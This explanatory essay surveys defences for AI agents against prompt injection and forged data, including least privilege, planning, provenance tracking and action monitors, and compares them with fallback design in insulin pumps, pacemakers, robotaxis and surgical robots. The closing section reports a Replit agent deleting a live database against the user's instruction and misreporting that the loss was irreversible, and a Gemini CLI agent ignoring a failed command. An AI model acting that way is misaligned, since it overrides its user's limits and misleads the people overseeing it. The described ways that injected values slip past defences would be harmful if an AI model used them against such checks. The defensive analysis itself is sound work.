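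Simplex does not transfer directly to AI agents. Engineers can calculate how an extra unit of insulin will affect glucose, but nobody can calculate how an email will affect a company, so a designer can't define a recovery region for an agent. Designers instead restrict which actions an agent can take and which data can influence those actions.

### Giving an agent fewer permissions

Least privilege is an old security rule that gives a program only the access its job requires. An agent that summarises reviews does not need a tool that makes purchases. If the software around the agent withholds a tool, no input can make the agent use it. The rule depends on the designer knowing what the job requires, and it does not protect the tools the agent keeps. The hospital's agent has to pay suppliers, so a forged account number can still misdirect a payment.

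Some designs set permissions for each task. Progent uses a language model to turn the user's request into a list of allowed and forbidden tool calls. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested Progent on AgentDyn, a public set of 60 shopping, programming and everyday tasks in which the agent often learns its next step from what it reads. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, completed 46.7% of the tasks without a defence and 6.7% with Progent. Progent set the permissions from the initial request, before the agent had found the information that many tasks depend on.

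Narrow permissions did not stop every attack either. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) ran Progent on AgentDojo, an older test with simulated banking, chat, travel and office tools, and some attacks still succeeded in most combinations of model and setting. An attacker often needs only a tool that the task legitimately uses, called with a different recipient. Both teams were promoting their own defences, so they had little incentive to tune Progent well.

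### Planning before reading

An agent can also plan its steps before it reads any untrusted text. If the software then holds the agent to that plan, a malicious web page cannot add a step. The plan doesn't protect the values used in those steps, which is why it did little against false data in the study by Choi and colleagues.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, found the same gap with a test they built. Each of its 144 pairs has a clean case and a case in which the attacker leaves the intended action alone but changes a value, such as the recipient of a payment. One defence they tested, DRIFT, works out an expected sequence of steps from the user's request and compares the agent's actions with it. With the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, DRIFT cut successful attacks from 93.1% to 39.6%, and the agent completed 86.1% of clean tasks, compared with 90.3% without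 a defence.

How much planning first hurts an agent's performance depends heavily on the task. Paying a bill takes a few predictable steps, but an agent fixing a program has to look at it to learn what is broken. Ma and colleagues report that DRIFT cut the share of tasks completed on AgentDyn from 46.7% to 18.3%. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that later steps depend on information the agent has not yet seen, so a plan made at the start goes out of date. Planning first therefore suits routine office work much better than open-ended work.

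### Tracking where each value came from

Provenance tracking lets the agent read anything but restricts which sources may supply the important values in an action. CaMeL, a 2025 design, works roughly as follows. Suppose a user asks the hospital agent to pay this month's insulin invoice.

1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
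2. Ordinary software runs the program and records the source of every value.
3. Before the payment, the software compares those sources with a policy, which might require that account numbers come from the hospital's own supplier list.
4. A forged account number came from the invoice, so the software blocks the payment.

The last two steps don't use a language model, so an attacker cannot change the software's decision with persuasive text. This guarantee holds only if the policy is correct and the trusted sources are uncorrupted. The extra zero in the hospital's stock database would pass the check, because the policy treats that database as trusted.

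CaMeL and Fides, another design for agents, belong to a family of methods called information-flow control. These methods label each piece of data by how much the system trusts it, and a result takes the label of its least trusted input. If a hospital adds up 20 invoice lines and a stranger wrote one of them, the total is untrusted. This rule makes the method reliable but restrictive, because untrusted labels spread through a long task until sensitive actions have few values they may use.

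The results from Wang and colleagues with Qwen3.6-27B show the cost:

| Defence | Clean tasks completed | User's task completed during an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 3.5% | 93.1% |
| DRIFT | 86.1% | 44.4% | 39.6% |
| AuthorityFlow | 82.6% | 27.1% | 9.0% |
| CaMeL | 43.8% | 29.2% | 0.7% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many clean tasks as it did without the defense. With GPT-4o, task completion fell similarly, from 81.9% to 39.6%. Strict tracking reduced task completion by about as much in the study by Choi and colleagues, so the loss is probably not specific to one team's test cases.

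AuthorityFlow, the researchers' own defence, checks whether the source of each value has the authority to settle that fact for the task at hand. For example, a customer review may help an agent choose a restaurant but has no authority over where to send money. A language model traces the sources, so the check is not guaranteed to be right, and the 9.0% figure comes only from a test the same researchers wrote. AuthorityFlow blocks a suspicious call but does not repair it. When the researchers added a step that proposed a corrected value, the agent finished the user's task in 58.3% of the attacked cases.

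Ma and colleagues designed ROPE to keep the guarantee while letting the system complete more tasks. For each tool that can change something, designers first list the sensitive values, such as the recipient of an email. For each task, a language model that reads only trusted material chooses which sources may supply those values. It can choose from the user's request, a sender the user named and the system can authenticate, and the user's own protected records. Ordinary software then blocks any action whose sensitive value does not appear in an accepted source.

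If a user tells an agent to follow Alice's instructions, ROPE accepts an account number from Alice's authenticated email but rejects the same number if it appears only in a stranger's email. ROPE therefore guarantees that a value found only in text a stranger could write never reaches a protected setting, however the stranger words it. The guarantee depends on working authentication, trustworthy tools and a complete list of sensitive values. It doesn't ensure that the value is correct, because Alice may have made a mistake. It also doesn't prevent the agent from misleading its user in a written answer.

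In the AgentDyn test, an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without a defence. With ROPE, 0.3% of attacks succeeded. Across four models, agents with ROPE completed up to 84% as many tasks as undefended agents. The test is public, but the researchers ran it on their own system.

Lim and colleagues later compared ROPE with their own system, SPILLWAY, and reported that some attacks got past ROPE in three of seven settings. Apart from a few fixed exceptions, SPILLWAY lets an action go only to a destination that the user named or that a tool returned in a fixed field, such as an email's sender or a payment's account. This check relies on injected instructions usually arriving as free text, and it doesn't need a language model to set rules for each task. A second model can approve some of the actions that the check refuses.

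SPILLWAY blocked AgentDojo's standard attack every time in 12 combinations of model and setting. It added less than half a second per task, compared with up to 22.7 seconds for three other defences. However, one of SPILLWAY's rules removes text in the exact format that this attack uses. A test with an automated attacker that did not rely on the format is therefore better evidence, and that attacker succeeded 0.6% of the time on average.

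SPILLWAY's guarantee covers where an action goes but not what it contains, so an agent could still send false figures to the right person. The guarantee also assumes that attackers can write only free text. But someone who emails the agent puts their own address in the sender field, so a message that asks for a reply could pass the basic check.

### Checking each action before it runs

Designers can also check each proposed action just before it happens. The strongest version compares the action with an official record, as in the network-management test by Shayoni and colleagues. Most actions have no such record, so developers use a language model to judge them.

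ActGuard limits the effect of false inputs without holding the agent to a fixed plan. At each step, the agent predicts which tools it might reasonably use next. If it then picks a tool it didn't predict, the software looks for the piece of outside text that caused the change. A second model checks whether that text is a malicious instruction, and if so, the software hides it and the agent chooses again. ActGuard also traces the source of values such as addresses, even when the agent picks an expected tool.

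In the team's own tests on AgentDyn and AgentDojo, agents with ActGuard completed nearly as many tasks under attack as without an attack, and few attacks succeeded. ActGuard can't guarantee protection, because the second model can be wrong. ActGuard can also miss a forged account number on an ordinary invoice, because it looks for instructions and the invoice contains none.

MELON, an earlier check, has a related weakness. It runs the task again with the user's request hidden and flags an attack if the agent still takes the same action, since outside text must have caused it. That works when a web page contains an instruction to make a payment. But if the user requested the payment and the page only supplied a false account number, the agent won't make the payment when the request is hidden, so MELON doesn't flag the attack. This is probably why 79.2% of the attacks by Wang, Ma and colleagues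 succeeded against it.

A check can also test whether an action suits the agent's purpose. An agent that plans travel may have permission to read every file in a company, but it has no reason to open the payroll. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) turned each agent's policies, role and settings into a profile of its purpose, then sorted requests into four classes, from legitimate use to attack. Their average score was 79% with the profile, up from 45% with the raw settings alone, on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms.

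That result comes from 887 samples the team generated with a language model, so it may not carry over to real requests. Their test on more than 10,000 AgentDojo runs is more convincing, because the state of the simulated environment showed whether an attack had worked. Given one attacked run and one normal run, the profile-based monitor rated the attacked run more suspicious 94.9% of the time, against 90.9% for an existing monitor. But it scored the runs after they had finished, so it could help a company find a misdirected payment but not prevent one.

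### Asking a person

Human approval is meant to ensure that an agent takes no serious action without someone's consent. It assumes that the person has time to intervene, enough information to judge the request, and the attention to use it. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation by an FDA official, lists ways these conditions can fail. A machine may complete a mistaken action before the user can interrupt it. Clinicians may defer to a system over their own judgement even when the system is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. People who handle a device less often may lose track of the patient's condition.

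The agents that Choi and colleagues attacked asked for permission, but their requests left out or misstated the facts that mattered. A useful request from the hospital's agent would show the new account number, the document it came from, and the account number used for the last payment. Software rather than the model should fill in these details, because a misled model would repeat its mistake in the request.

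Automated tests of agents usually run without people, so they don't show how often a reviewer would catch a bad action or how much work would be delayed waiting for an answer. The reviewer's time is easier to estimate. If an agent makes 200 tool calls a day and a person spends 20 seconds on each, approval takes 67 minutes, and by the end the person is probably clicking without reading. If provenance tracking picks out the five calls in which a stranger supplied a sensitive value, the person can spend five minutes checking each one by phone and finish in 25 minutes. Approval therefore works best for actions that another check has already refused.

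### The FDA's two-axis scheme

How strict the limits should be depends on what the system does. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper outlines a possible way to rank their risk on two axes, how independently a function acts and how much harm follows if someone relies on a wrong output.

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four levels on the first axis. The hospital's stock agent could work at any of them:

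| Level of independence | What the stock agent would do (invented) |
|---|---|
| Informs without directing | Reports that 20 vials remain |
| Informs and directs an action | Tells the ward to order 50 vials today |
| Acts under a professional's supervision | Prepares the order for a pharmacist to approve |
| Acts fully autonomously | Places the order |

The second axis separates functions that act equally independently but differ in risk. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The FDA is also considering placing measurement functions higher on this axis, even though they only inform, because users often cannot check the result themselves. The recalled glucose sensors, for example, harmed people without delivering any treatment.

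*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the scheme with ISO 14971, a standard that considers both the probability and the severity of harm. More independence means less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to reach the patient. Human approval lowers the agent's independence, while a dose or payment cap lowers the consequences of its errors. A maker could therefore let a function act alone if a low enough cap made its errors minor.

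Neither axis measures how easily a false input can reach the system. Two agents that order the same drug with the same independence would rank equally, even if one reads only the hospital's records and the other reads email from anyone. The paper includes a separate question about whether AI agents' multi-step action, use of outside tools and fewer chances for human review call for extra evaluation or oversight, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

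The scheme is far from being a rule. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that presents the paper, describes the paper as a basis for discussion, not draft or final guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper does not say what evidence a maker would need at each position or how the positions relate to existing device classes. MedTech Dive reported after the paper appeared that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so the FDA still has time to settle these questions.

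The FDA's paper had drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but objects that makers and reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on either. It also warns that in a grid, a small difference in description can bring a much heavier burden, so makers may design around the boundaries instead of the risk. The Chamber represents companies that would bear the burden, but the warning is reasonable. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation changes its description but hardly its risk, and the FDA's paper doubts that such a disclaimer makes a recommendation less directive.

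### Do tight limits defeat the purpose?

Businesses use agents largely because nobody has to spell out every step in advance, and each limit takes away some of that freedom. Tests support this objection. With Progent, an agent completed a seventh as many tasks as before, and with CaMeL, fewer than half as many. The objection is strongest when an agent has to follow outsiders' advice, such as applying a fix that a maintainer recommends.

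The test scores overstate the loss in one respect, because a person may still be able to do a task that the software blocks. They also describe an agent that is not under attack. In the test by Wang, Ma and colleagues, the undefended agent finished the user's own task in only 3.5% of the attacked cases, so an agent without limits on its actions is not very useful under attack either.

A rough calculation shows when a limit is worth its cost. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks, one in 1,000 contains a forged value, and a person does each task that the agent can't, at $5 a task. The prices and the attack rate are invented, while the success rates are those that the team measured with Qwen3.6-27B:

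| Change | Extra tasks for people | Extra cost | Attacks prevented | Worth it if each attack would cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From no defence to AuthorityFlow | 7,640 | $38,200 | 84 | about $450 |
| From AuthorityFlow to CaMeL | 38,890 | $194,450 | 8 | about $23,300 |

If the payment software caps each payment at $1,000, the first change is probably worthwhile but the second is not. A cap can therefore replace much of the more expensive protection, as long as a limit on total payments stops an attacker from repeating the attack. The thresholds fall tenfold if one task in 100 contains a forged value, and attackers are likely to send more forgeries to an agent that often accepts them.

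By this calculation, strict limits are justified wherever an error could injure someone, because one wrong drug order could easily do more than $23,300 of harm. Even then, the limits need not cover everything the agent does. ROPE allows every read-only action and checks only the few values that could cause harm. The hospital's agent could therefore search supplier websites freely, while the software would refuse any account number not on the hospital's list.

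## What should a system do when it cannot trust its inputs?

When a check rejects an input, or the input stops arriving, the system needs a fallback, a simpler behaviour to switch to. One possible fallback is to do nothing. This is harmless in a program that summarises reviews, but a pacemaker that does nothing can kill a patient who depends on it.

Designers have four main kinds of fallback, and each needs different conditions:

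| Fallback | What it needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A safe place or state to stop in | A car stops in the middle of a junction |
| Hold the last action | A short gap, a slow process, and a last action based on a true input | A pump keeps giving a high dose that a false reading caused |
| Switch to a preset behaviour | A preset that is tolerable without the missing input and that someone keeps up to date | A preset insulin rate is too high after exercise |
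| Hand over to a person | Someone who is free, has time, and can see what is wrong | Hundreds of cars ask for help at once |

Many systems combine them. The redesigned 737 MAX stops MCAS when its sensors disagree and leaves the pilots to fly without it.

### An insulin pump that loses its readings

The radio link between a glucose sensor and a pump can drop out for ordinary reasons, for instance when the user's body lies between them. Tandem's Control-IQ software handles a gap in stages:

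1. For the first 20 minutes, it goes on adjusting the insulin without new readings.
2. After that, it stops adjusting, and the pump returns to the background rate that the user and doctor set in advance.
3. An alert tells the user that the readings have stopped, so the user can test with a blood glucose meter and dose by hand.
4. When the readings return, automatic dosing resumes.

In the first stage, the system does something like holding its last action. In the second it uses a preset, and in the third it hands over to a person. The software fault that Tandem began correcting in February 2025 arose in such a gap.

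The invented patient from earlier sections, who needs 1.2 units an hour, shows why the pump doesn't simply hold its last rate. As before, each extra unit lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL, and each missing unit raises it by 30. Suppose the readings stop at bedtime and nobody notices for eight hours:

| Fallback | Glucose in the morning if it was 190 at bedtime | If it was 90 at bedtime |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all insulin | 478 | 378 |
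| Hold the last rate | 46 | 186 |
| Return to a preset 1.2 units an hour | 190 | 90 |
| Use the lower of the last rate and the preset | 190 | 186 |

Holding the last rate is dangerous after a high reading because the pump keeps giving extra insulin long after the patient needs it. Stopping delivery is even worse, although it might seem cautious.

The preset does best here partly because we assumed it matches the patient's needs exactly. After an evening of exercise, the patient might need only 0.9 units an hour. The preset would then lower glucose by 9 an hour, and a patient who went to bed at 90 would reach 70, where low glucose starts to become dangerous, in a little over two hours. Taking the lower of the two rates would give 0.8 units, and glucose would rise slowly instead. Insulet's Omnipod 5 pump follows a similar rule, giving the lower of the preset rate and a rate it has learned from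 the user's recent insulin use.

Both pumps fall back on preset rates, which people with diabetes used for decades before automatic dosing. Doctors therefore know the risks, and users know how to manage them. A fallback that nobody uses in normal life has not been tested in this way.

These designs respond to a missing reading, which is easy to detect. The recalled Libre 3 sensors kept sending numbers, so a fallback triggered by a gap would not have started.

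### A pacemaker surrounded by electrical noise

A pacemaker has the harder task of noticing that a signal is arriving but means nothing. Electrical noise from a machine or a damaged lead can look like a natural beat, which would make the pacemaker withhold its pulse. Many pacemakers deal with such noise roughly as follows:

1. After each sensed beat, the device starts a short waiting period.
2. If more signals keep arriving during that period, they are coming faster than a heart can beat, because heart muscle needs time to recover.
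3. The device classes those signals as noise. It can no longer tell whether the heart is beating.
4. It stops responding to what it senses and sends pulses at a fixed rhythm.
5. When the noise ends, it goes back to pacing on demand.

A pacemaker can check whether its input is plausible and switch to preset pacing when it detects noise. This can cause harm because the heart may be beating normally even when the signal is noisy, and the pacemaker's pulses then compete with the natural beats. A pulse that lands while the heart is recovering from a beat can, in rare cases, trigger a dangerous rhythm. Some models therefore let the doctor choose whether the device paces or withholds pulses during noise.

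The check also misses interference that imitates a heartbeat at a believable rate, so the pacemaker withholds its pulses as if the beats were real.

### A rule for when to switch

Suppose that continuing on a false input costs C, that the fallback costs F, and that the input is false with probability p. Continuing costs p × C on average. The fallback costs F whether or not the input was false. The system should therefore switch when p × C is greater than F, or

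p > F / C.

If F is 2 and C is 50, the system should switch once the chance that the input is false exceeds 4%, even though the input is still probably true.

Suppose a pacemaker senses a signal that could be a natural beat or noise. If it mistakes noise for a beat, it withholds pacing, and a patient who depends on pacing could faint or die. We set the harm of this mistake, C, at 50. Fixed pacing carries a small risk, so we set its harm, F, at 2. The pacemaker should switch to fixed pacing when the probability of noise exceeds F/C, which is 4% for this patient. For a patient whose own heart keeps up a reasonable rhythm, a few withheld pulses matter little. If C is only 4 for this patient, the threshold is 50%.

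When the chance of noise is 20%, the expected harm of continuing to respond to sensed signals is 10 for the first patient and 0.8 for the second, compared with 2 for fixed pacing. The device should therefore switch to fixed pacing for the first patient and continue for the second. The second patient's F is probably higher than 2, because there are more natural beats for the pulses to collide with.

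The rule assumes that the fallback removes all the harm of a false input. If some harm R remains, the threshold rises to F / (C − R), so a fallback that prevents almost none of the harm is rarely worth using. Nobody knows p exactly, but the designer only has to judge whether it is above or below the threshold, which is much easier when the threshold is 4% than when it is near the likely value of p.

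### When the fallback does the harm

Boston Scientific's ACCOLADE pacemakers have a fallback called Safety Mode, which maintains basic pacing after a critical component fails. In December 2024 the company recalled some of these pacemakers because a manufacturing fault could trigger Safety Mode and leave patients worse off. A company spokesperson put the number at about 203,000 worldwide, according to MedTech Dive.

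FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024) traces the problem to the battery's cathode, one of its two electrodes. The fault could prevent the battery from supplying enough power when the pacemaker needed more than usual, such as when it was sending data by radio. The device then reset. Three resets within 48 hours put the pacemaker into Safety Mode, according to FDA's *Pacemaker Recall*.

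Safety Mode is permanent, so the patient needs an operation to replace the pacemaker. It may also limit the device to "unipolar" sensing and pacing, in which the pacemaker's metal case serves as one of the two electrodes. This arrangement picks up signals from the chest muscles more easily, and the pacemaker can mistake them for heartbeats and withhold its pulse. The FDA warned that interrupted pacing could cause serious injury or death.

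The mode also uses more power than normal operation, which shortens the life of a battery that was already too weak. It can make the device's estimate of remaining battery life wrong, so doctors could not rely on that estimate to decide how soon to operate.

Most of the activations happened during follow-up visits, when staff were reading data from the device, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA and Boston Scientific issue urgent alert about pacemaker failures*. These routine checks, meant to protect patients, drew the extra power. Both patients known at the time to have died depended on pacing.

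The FDA's first recall notice listed 832 injuries and two deaths. Later recalls covered more than one million pacemakers (Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers*). By 18 March 2026, Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries, according to the FDA. The agency does not break down the injuries by cause, so the total does not show how many patients were hurt by interrupted pacing itself.

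The pacemaker applied the same trigger to everyone, although F in the switching rule differed widely between patients. Safety Mode meant an operation that could wait for someone whose heart can manage alone, but for someone who depends on pacing, it could do the same harm as the failure it was meant to prevent. If F is 40 and C is 50, the device should switch only when it estimates the probability of a critical failure at more than 80%. According to the FDA, Boston Scientific drew this distinction between patients in its December 2024 letter to customers. Once a device had entered Safety Mode, the company recommended immediate replacement for patients at high risk and non-urgent replacement for others.

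Safety Mode still makes sense for a pacemaker whose main electronics have failed, since basic pacing is better than none. But a dip in battery voltage under load could trigger the mode as if the dip were a critical failure, and nobody could then switch the pacemaker back. Only a clinic visit or remote monitoring could reveal that a pacemaker had entered Safety Mode.

Boston Scientific's fix added a milder fallback before the drastic one. Starting in August 2025, new software tested the battery and turned off the wireless link that drew the extra power if the battery was in poor enough condition. The patient would lose some convenience and perhaps remote monitoring, but not pacing.

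The new fallback had two faults. Near a magnet, the software misread the battery test and unnecessarily turned off the link in some patients, so a false input triggered the fallback. In other circumstances, it failed to turn the link off completely. The second update, released in March 2026, corrects both. The FDA also warned that a battery alarm in the new software might be oversensitive. A false alarm could lead a doctor to replace the pacemaker in an unnecessary operation. Boston Scientific now offers individual advice for each patient whose device raises the alarm.

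### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

The ACCOLADE fallback failed one patient at a time, whereas the fallback in Waymo's driverless cars, which worked well for single cars, failed across San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses. Many traffic lights went dark, and some cars stopped at them while others stopped in the middle of junctions.

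Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. When a car is unsure, it may ask a remote worker to confirm that it can go. The worker does not drive the car but can signal the safest action, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The car waits where it is until the worker answers, which combines two fallbacks, stopping and handing the decision to a person.

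Asking a person for help is sensible for one uncertain car when someone answers within seconds. But this depends on cars being uncertain at different times, and a power cut makes many of them uncertain at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of one power cut, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

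A backlog grows quickly when requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a car's request, so together they answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait five minutes for an answer, probably in a traffic lane.

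Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. The company detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon, and its cars had no notable trouble for hours. Requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of them. In the other cases, fewer than 64, someone had to retrieve the car.

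The count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, other drivers and congestion, so it doesn't show how much of the gridlock Waymo caused. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car themselves. Its own facilities also had power cuts, so it had started recalling cars at about 3 p.m.

Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" (Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*). "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," he said. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, Stanford's centre for internet law, some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers handle each car separately.

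Waymo made two changes that affect the fallback. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, which could help the company suspend service sooner than the hour it took before. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there the reason for the dark signals and reduces their requests. In the invented example, cutting requests from 60 to 30 a minute removes the queue without adding staff.

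The second change helps more but adds an input. A car that hesitates less because of a blackout marker depends on the marker being correct, so Waymo has to protect the marker and remove it promptly when the power returns.

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argued that the outage shows a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance (Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)). A useful rule would require companies to show how many simultaneous requests their staff can handle, and what the cars do when requests exceed that number. Pulling over to the kerb is much better than waiting at the junction, and Waymo eventually directed its fleet to pull over and park.

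### A surgical robot with a broken connection

The same questions arise, with less room for error, when the machine is inside a patient. On 2 and 3 December 2026 the FDA held a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated medical robots. According to FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), the workshop was meant to help the agency learn from makers, clinicians and patients and weigh benefits and risks.

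*FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), from Medmarc, an insurer of medical device makers, lists the planned topics as terminology, key technical considerations, probable benefits and risks, and future policy. The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems so far, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*.

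Existing guidance covers failures in a simpler case, robots that a surgeon controls or supervises. In September 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on what makers of these robots should submit about system stability, control delays, wireless technology and cybersecurity, according to *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026). The draft excludes autonomous robots and those operated from outside the operating room, although the FDA considers some of its recommendations relevant to them.

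When a remote operation loses its connection, each fallback carries a risk. Stopping might leave an instrument in a blood vessel. Holding the last action could mean holding position, which keeps the instrument still, or holding speed, which lets it keep cutting. A preset withdrawal could tear tissue if the instrument was gripping something. Handing over requires a surgeon in the room who can finish the operation, and the hospital may have chosen remote surgery because it had none. For the near future, remote surgery seems to require a qualified local team, at least for procedures that nobody can safely interrupt.

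### Forcing a system into its fallback

Anyone who can trigger a fallback can deny people the normal service. Someone who jams a glucose sensor's signal cannot choose the insulin dose, but can keep the pump at its preset rate. Someone who made traffic lights appear dark could slow a fleet of self-driving cars designed to be cautious. A system can also trigger its fallback without an attacker. The defibrillator described earlier misclassified interrupted connections as an attack and switched to a backup mode that shocked its owner.

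The switching rule has to account for attackers who force the fallback on purpose. If a fallback does 2 units of harm (F) and a false input that gets through does 50 (C), one forced fallback is much better than one false input. But an attacker who forces the fallback every day for a month does 60 units of harm, more than one false input does. Raising the threshold for switching would make the fallback harder to trigger, but would also let more false inputs through.

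Lowering F avoids that choice. If F falls from 2 to 1, the total for a month of forced fallbacks drops from 60 to 30 and the threshold from 4% to 2%, so the system can also react sooner to a doubtful input. This is why a preset rate that a patient can tolerate for days is valuable, and why Safety Mode was troublesome for patients who depended on pacing.

A system also needs a rule for when to resume normal operation. Control-IQ resumes when readings return, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight, and Safety Mode lasts until surgery. Automatic return suits brief, common interruptions, but it lets an attacker switch a system back and forth between normal and fallback modes. Staying in the fallback mode makes more sense when the cause is probably still present and a person can soon investigate, as a mechanic can after a landing.

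### What AI agents do when their tools fail

Medical devices have a designed fallback for inputs they cannot trust, but AI agents often improvise one. Earlier experiments found that agents mostly invent values when a tool fails without reporting an error, and that some agents still use a wrong result after checking it. Two accidents in July 2025 show what can happen when an agent can also make changes.

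Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. According to his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. It then moved the files one by one to a folder that did not exist, and on his Windows computer each move overwrote the previous file. If the agent had first checked that the folder existed, it would have found the problem before overwriting anything.

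In the same month, Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no more changes. When he asked why, its answer was that it had panicked after database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be wrong. The agent also reported that the deletion was irreversible, but Lemkin tried to restore the data anyway and succeeded. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

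Anthropic reported in February 2026 that on the most complex tasks, its coding agent Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. But an agent that asks when its instructions are unclear may not notice anything to ask about when a tool returns a false result that looks plausible.

Designers should therefore put the switch to a fallback in the software around the model, much as an artificial pancreas has an independent safety layer. That software can detect a timeout, an unexpectedly empty result, or two sources that disagree, and then limit what the agent may do next. The four fallbacks also apply to AI agents, with some differences.

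Stopping is safe only between steps. Suppose the hospital's agent orders 50 vials of insulin and the supplier's website never responds. If the agent retries, the ward may get 100 vials, and if it stops, the ward may get none. If each order has a unique number, the agent can safely retry with the same number, because the supplier can recognise the repeat and ignore it.

The preset for this agent could be a standing order of 35 vials a week, which matches the ward's normal use and can be placed without a stock figure. If the stock database shows 200 vials and the delivery records imply 20, the software cannot tell which is wrong, but it can still place the standing order. That order leaves the ward with a week's surplus if the database is right and keeps it from running out if the records are right.

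Asking a person works best when the question is rare and worth the time. Suppose a supplier's invoice for $10,000 shows a new account number, and a phone call to check it costs $5 of staff time. The switching rule gives a threshold of 0.05%, so the call is worthwhile even if only one in 2,000 changed account numbers is forged. For a $40 box of gloves, the threshold is 12.5%, and the agent could reasonably pay without asking. The agent should set aside only the doubtful invoice and continue with the others. Otherwise, anyone who can email it a strange invoice can halt the hospital's payments, and a batch of them could overwhelm the staff who answer its questions, as the dark signals overwhelmed Waymo's.

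An agent can undo many of its actions if the designer prepares for it. An insulin pump lacks this option because nobody can take insulin back out of the body. The agent can archive a file instead of deleting it, save an email as a draft, or choose a payment that the bank can recall. Being able to undo an action lowers C. If the hospital could recover nine in ten misdirected payments, the average loss on a forged invoice would fall from $10,000 to $1,000, and the threshold for calling would rise to 0.5%.

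An undo has to work without the agent's cooperation, since Lemkin's agent was wrong about whether one existed. Ordinary software can take a copy before each risky change and keep it where the agent lacks permission to delete it. Someone also has to notice the error while the copy still exists or the bank can still act, so the software should tell a person whenever it switches to a preset or finds a conflict between its sources.
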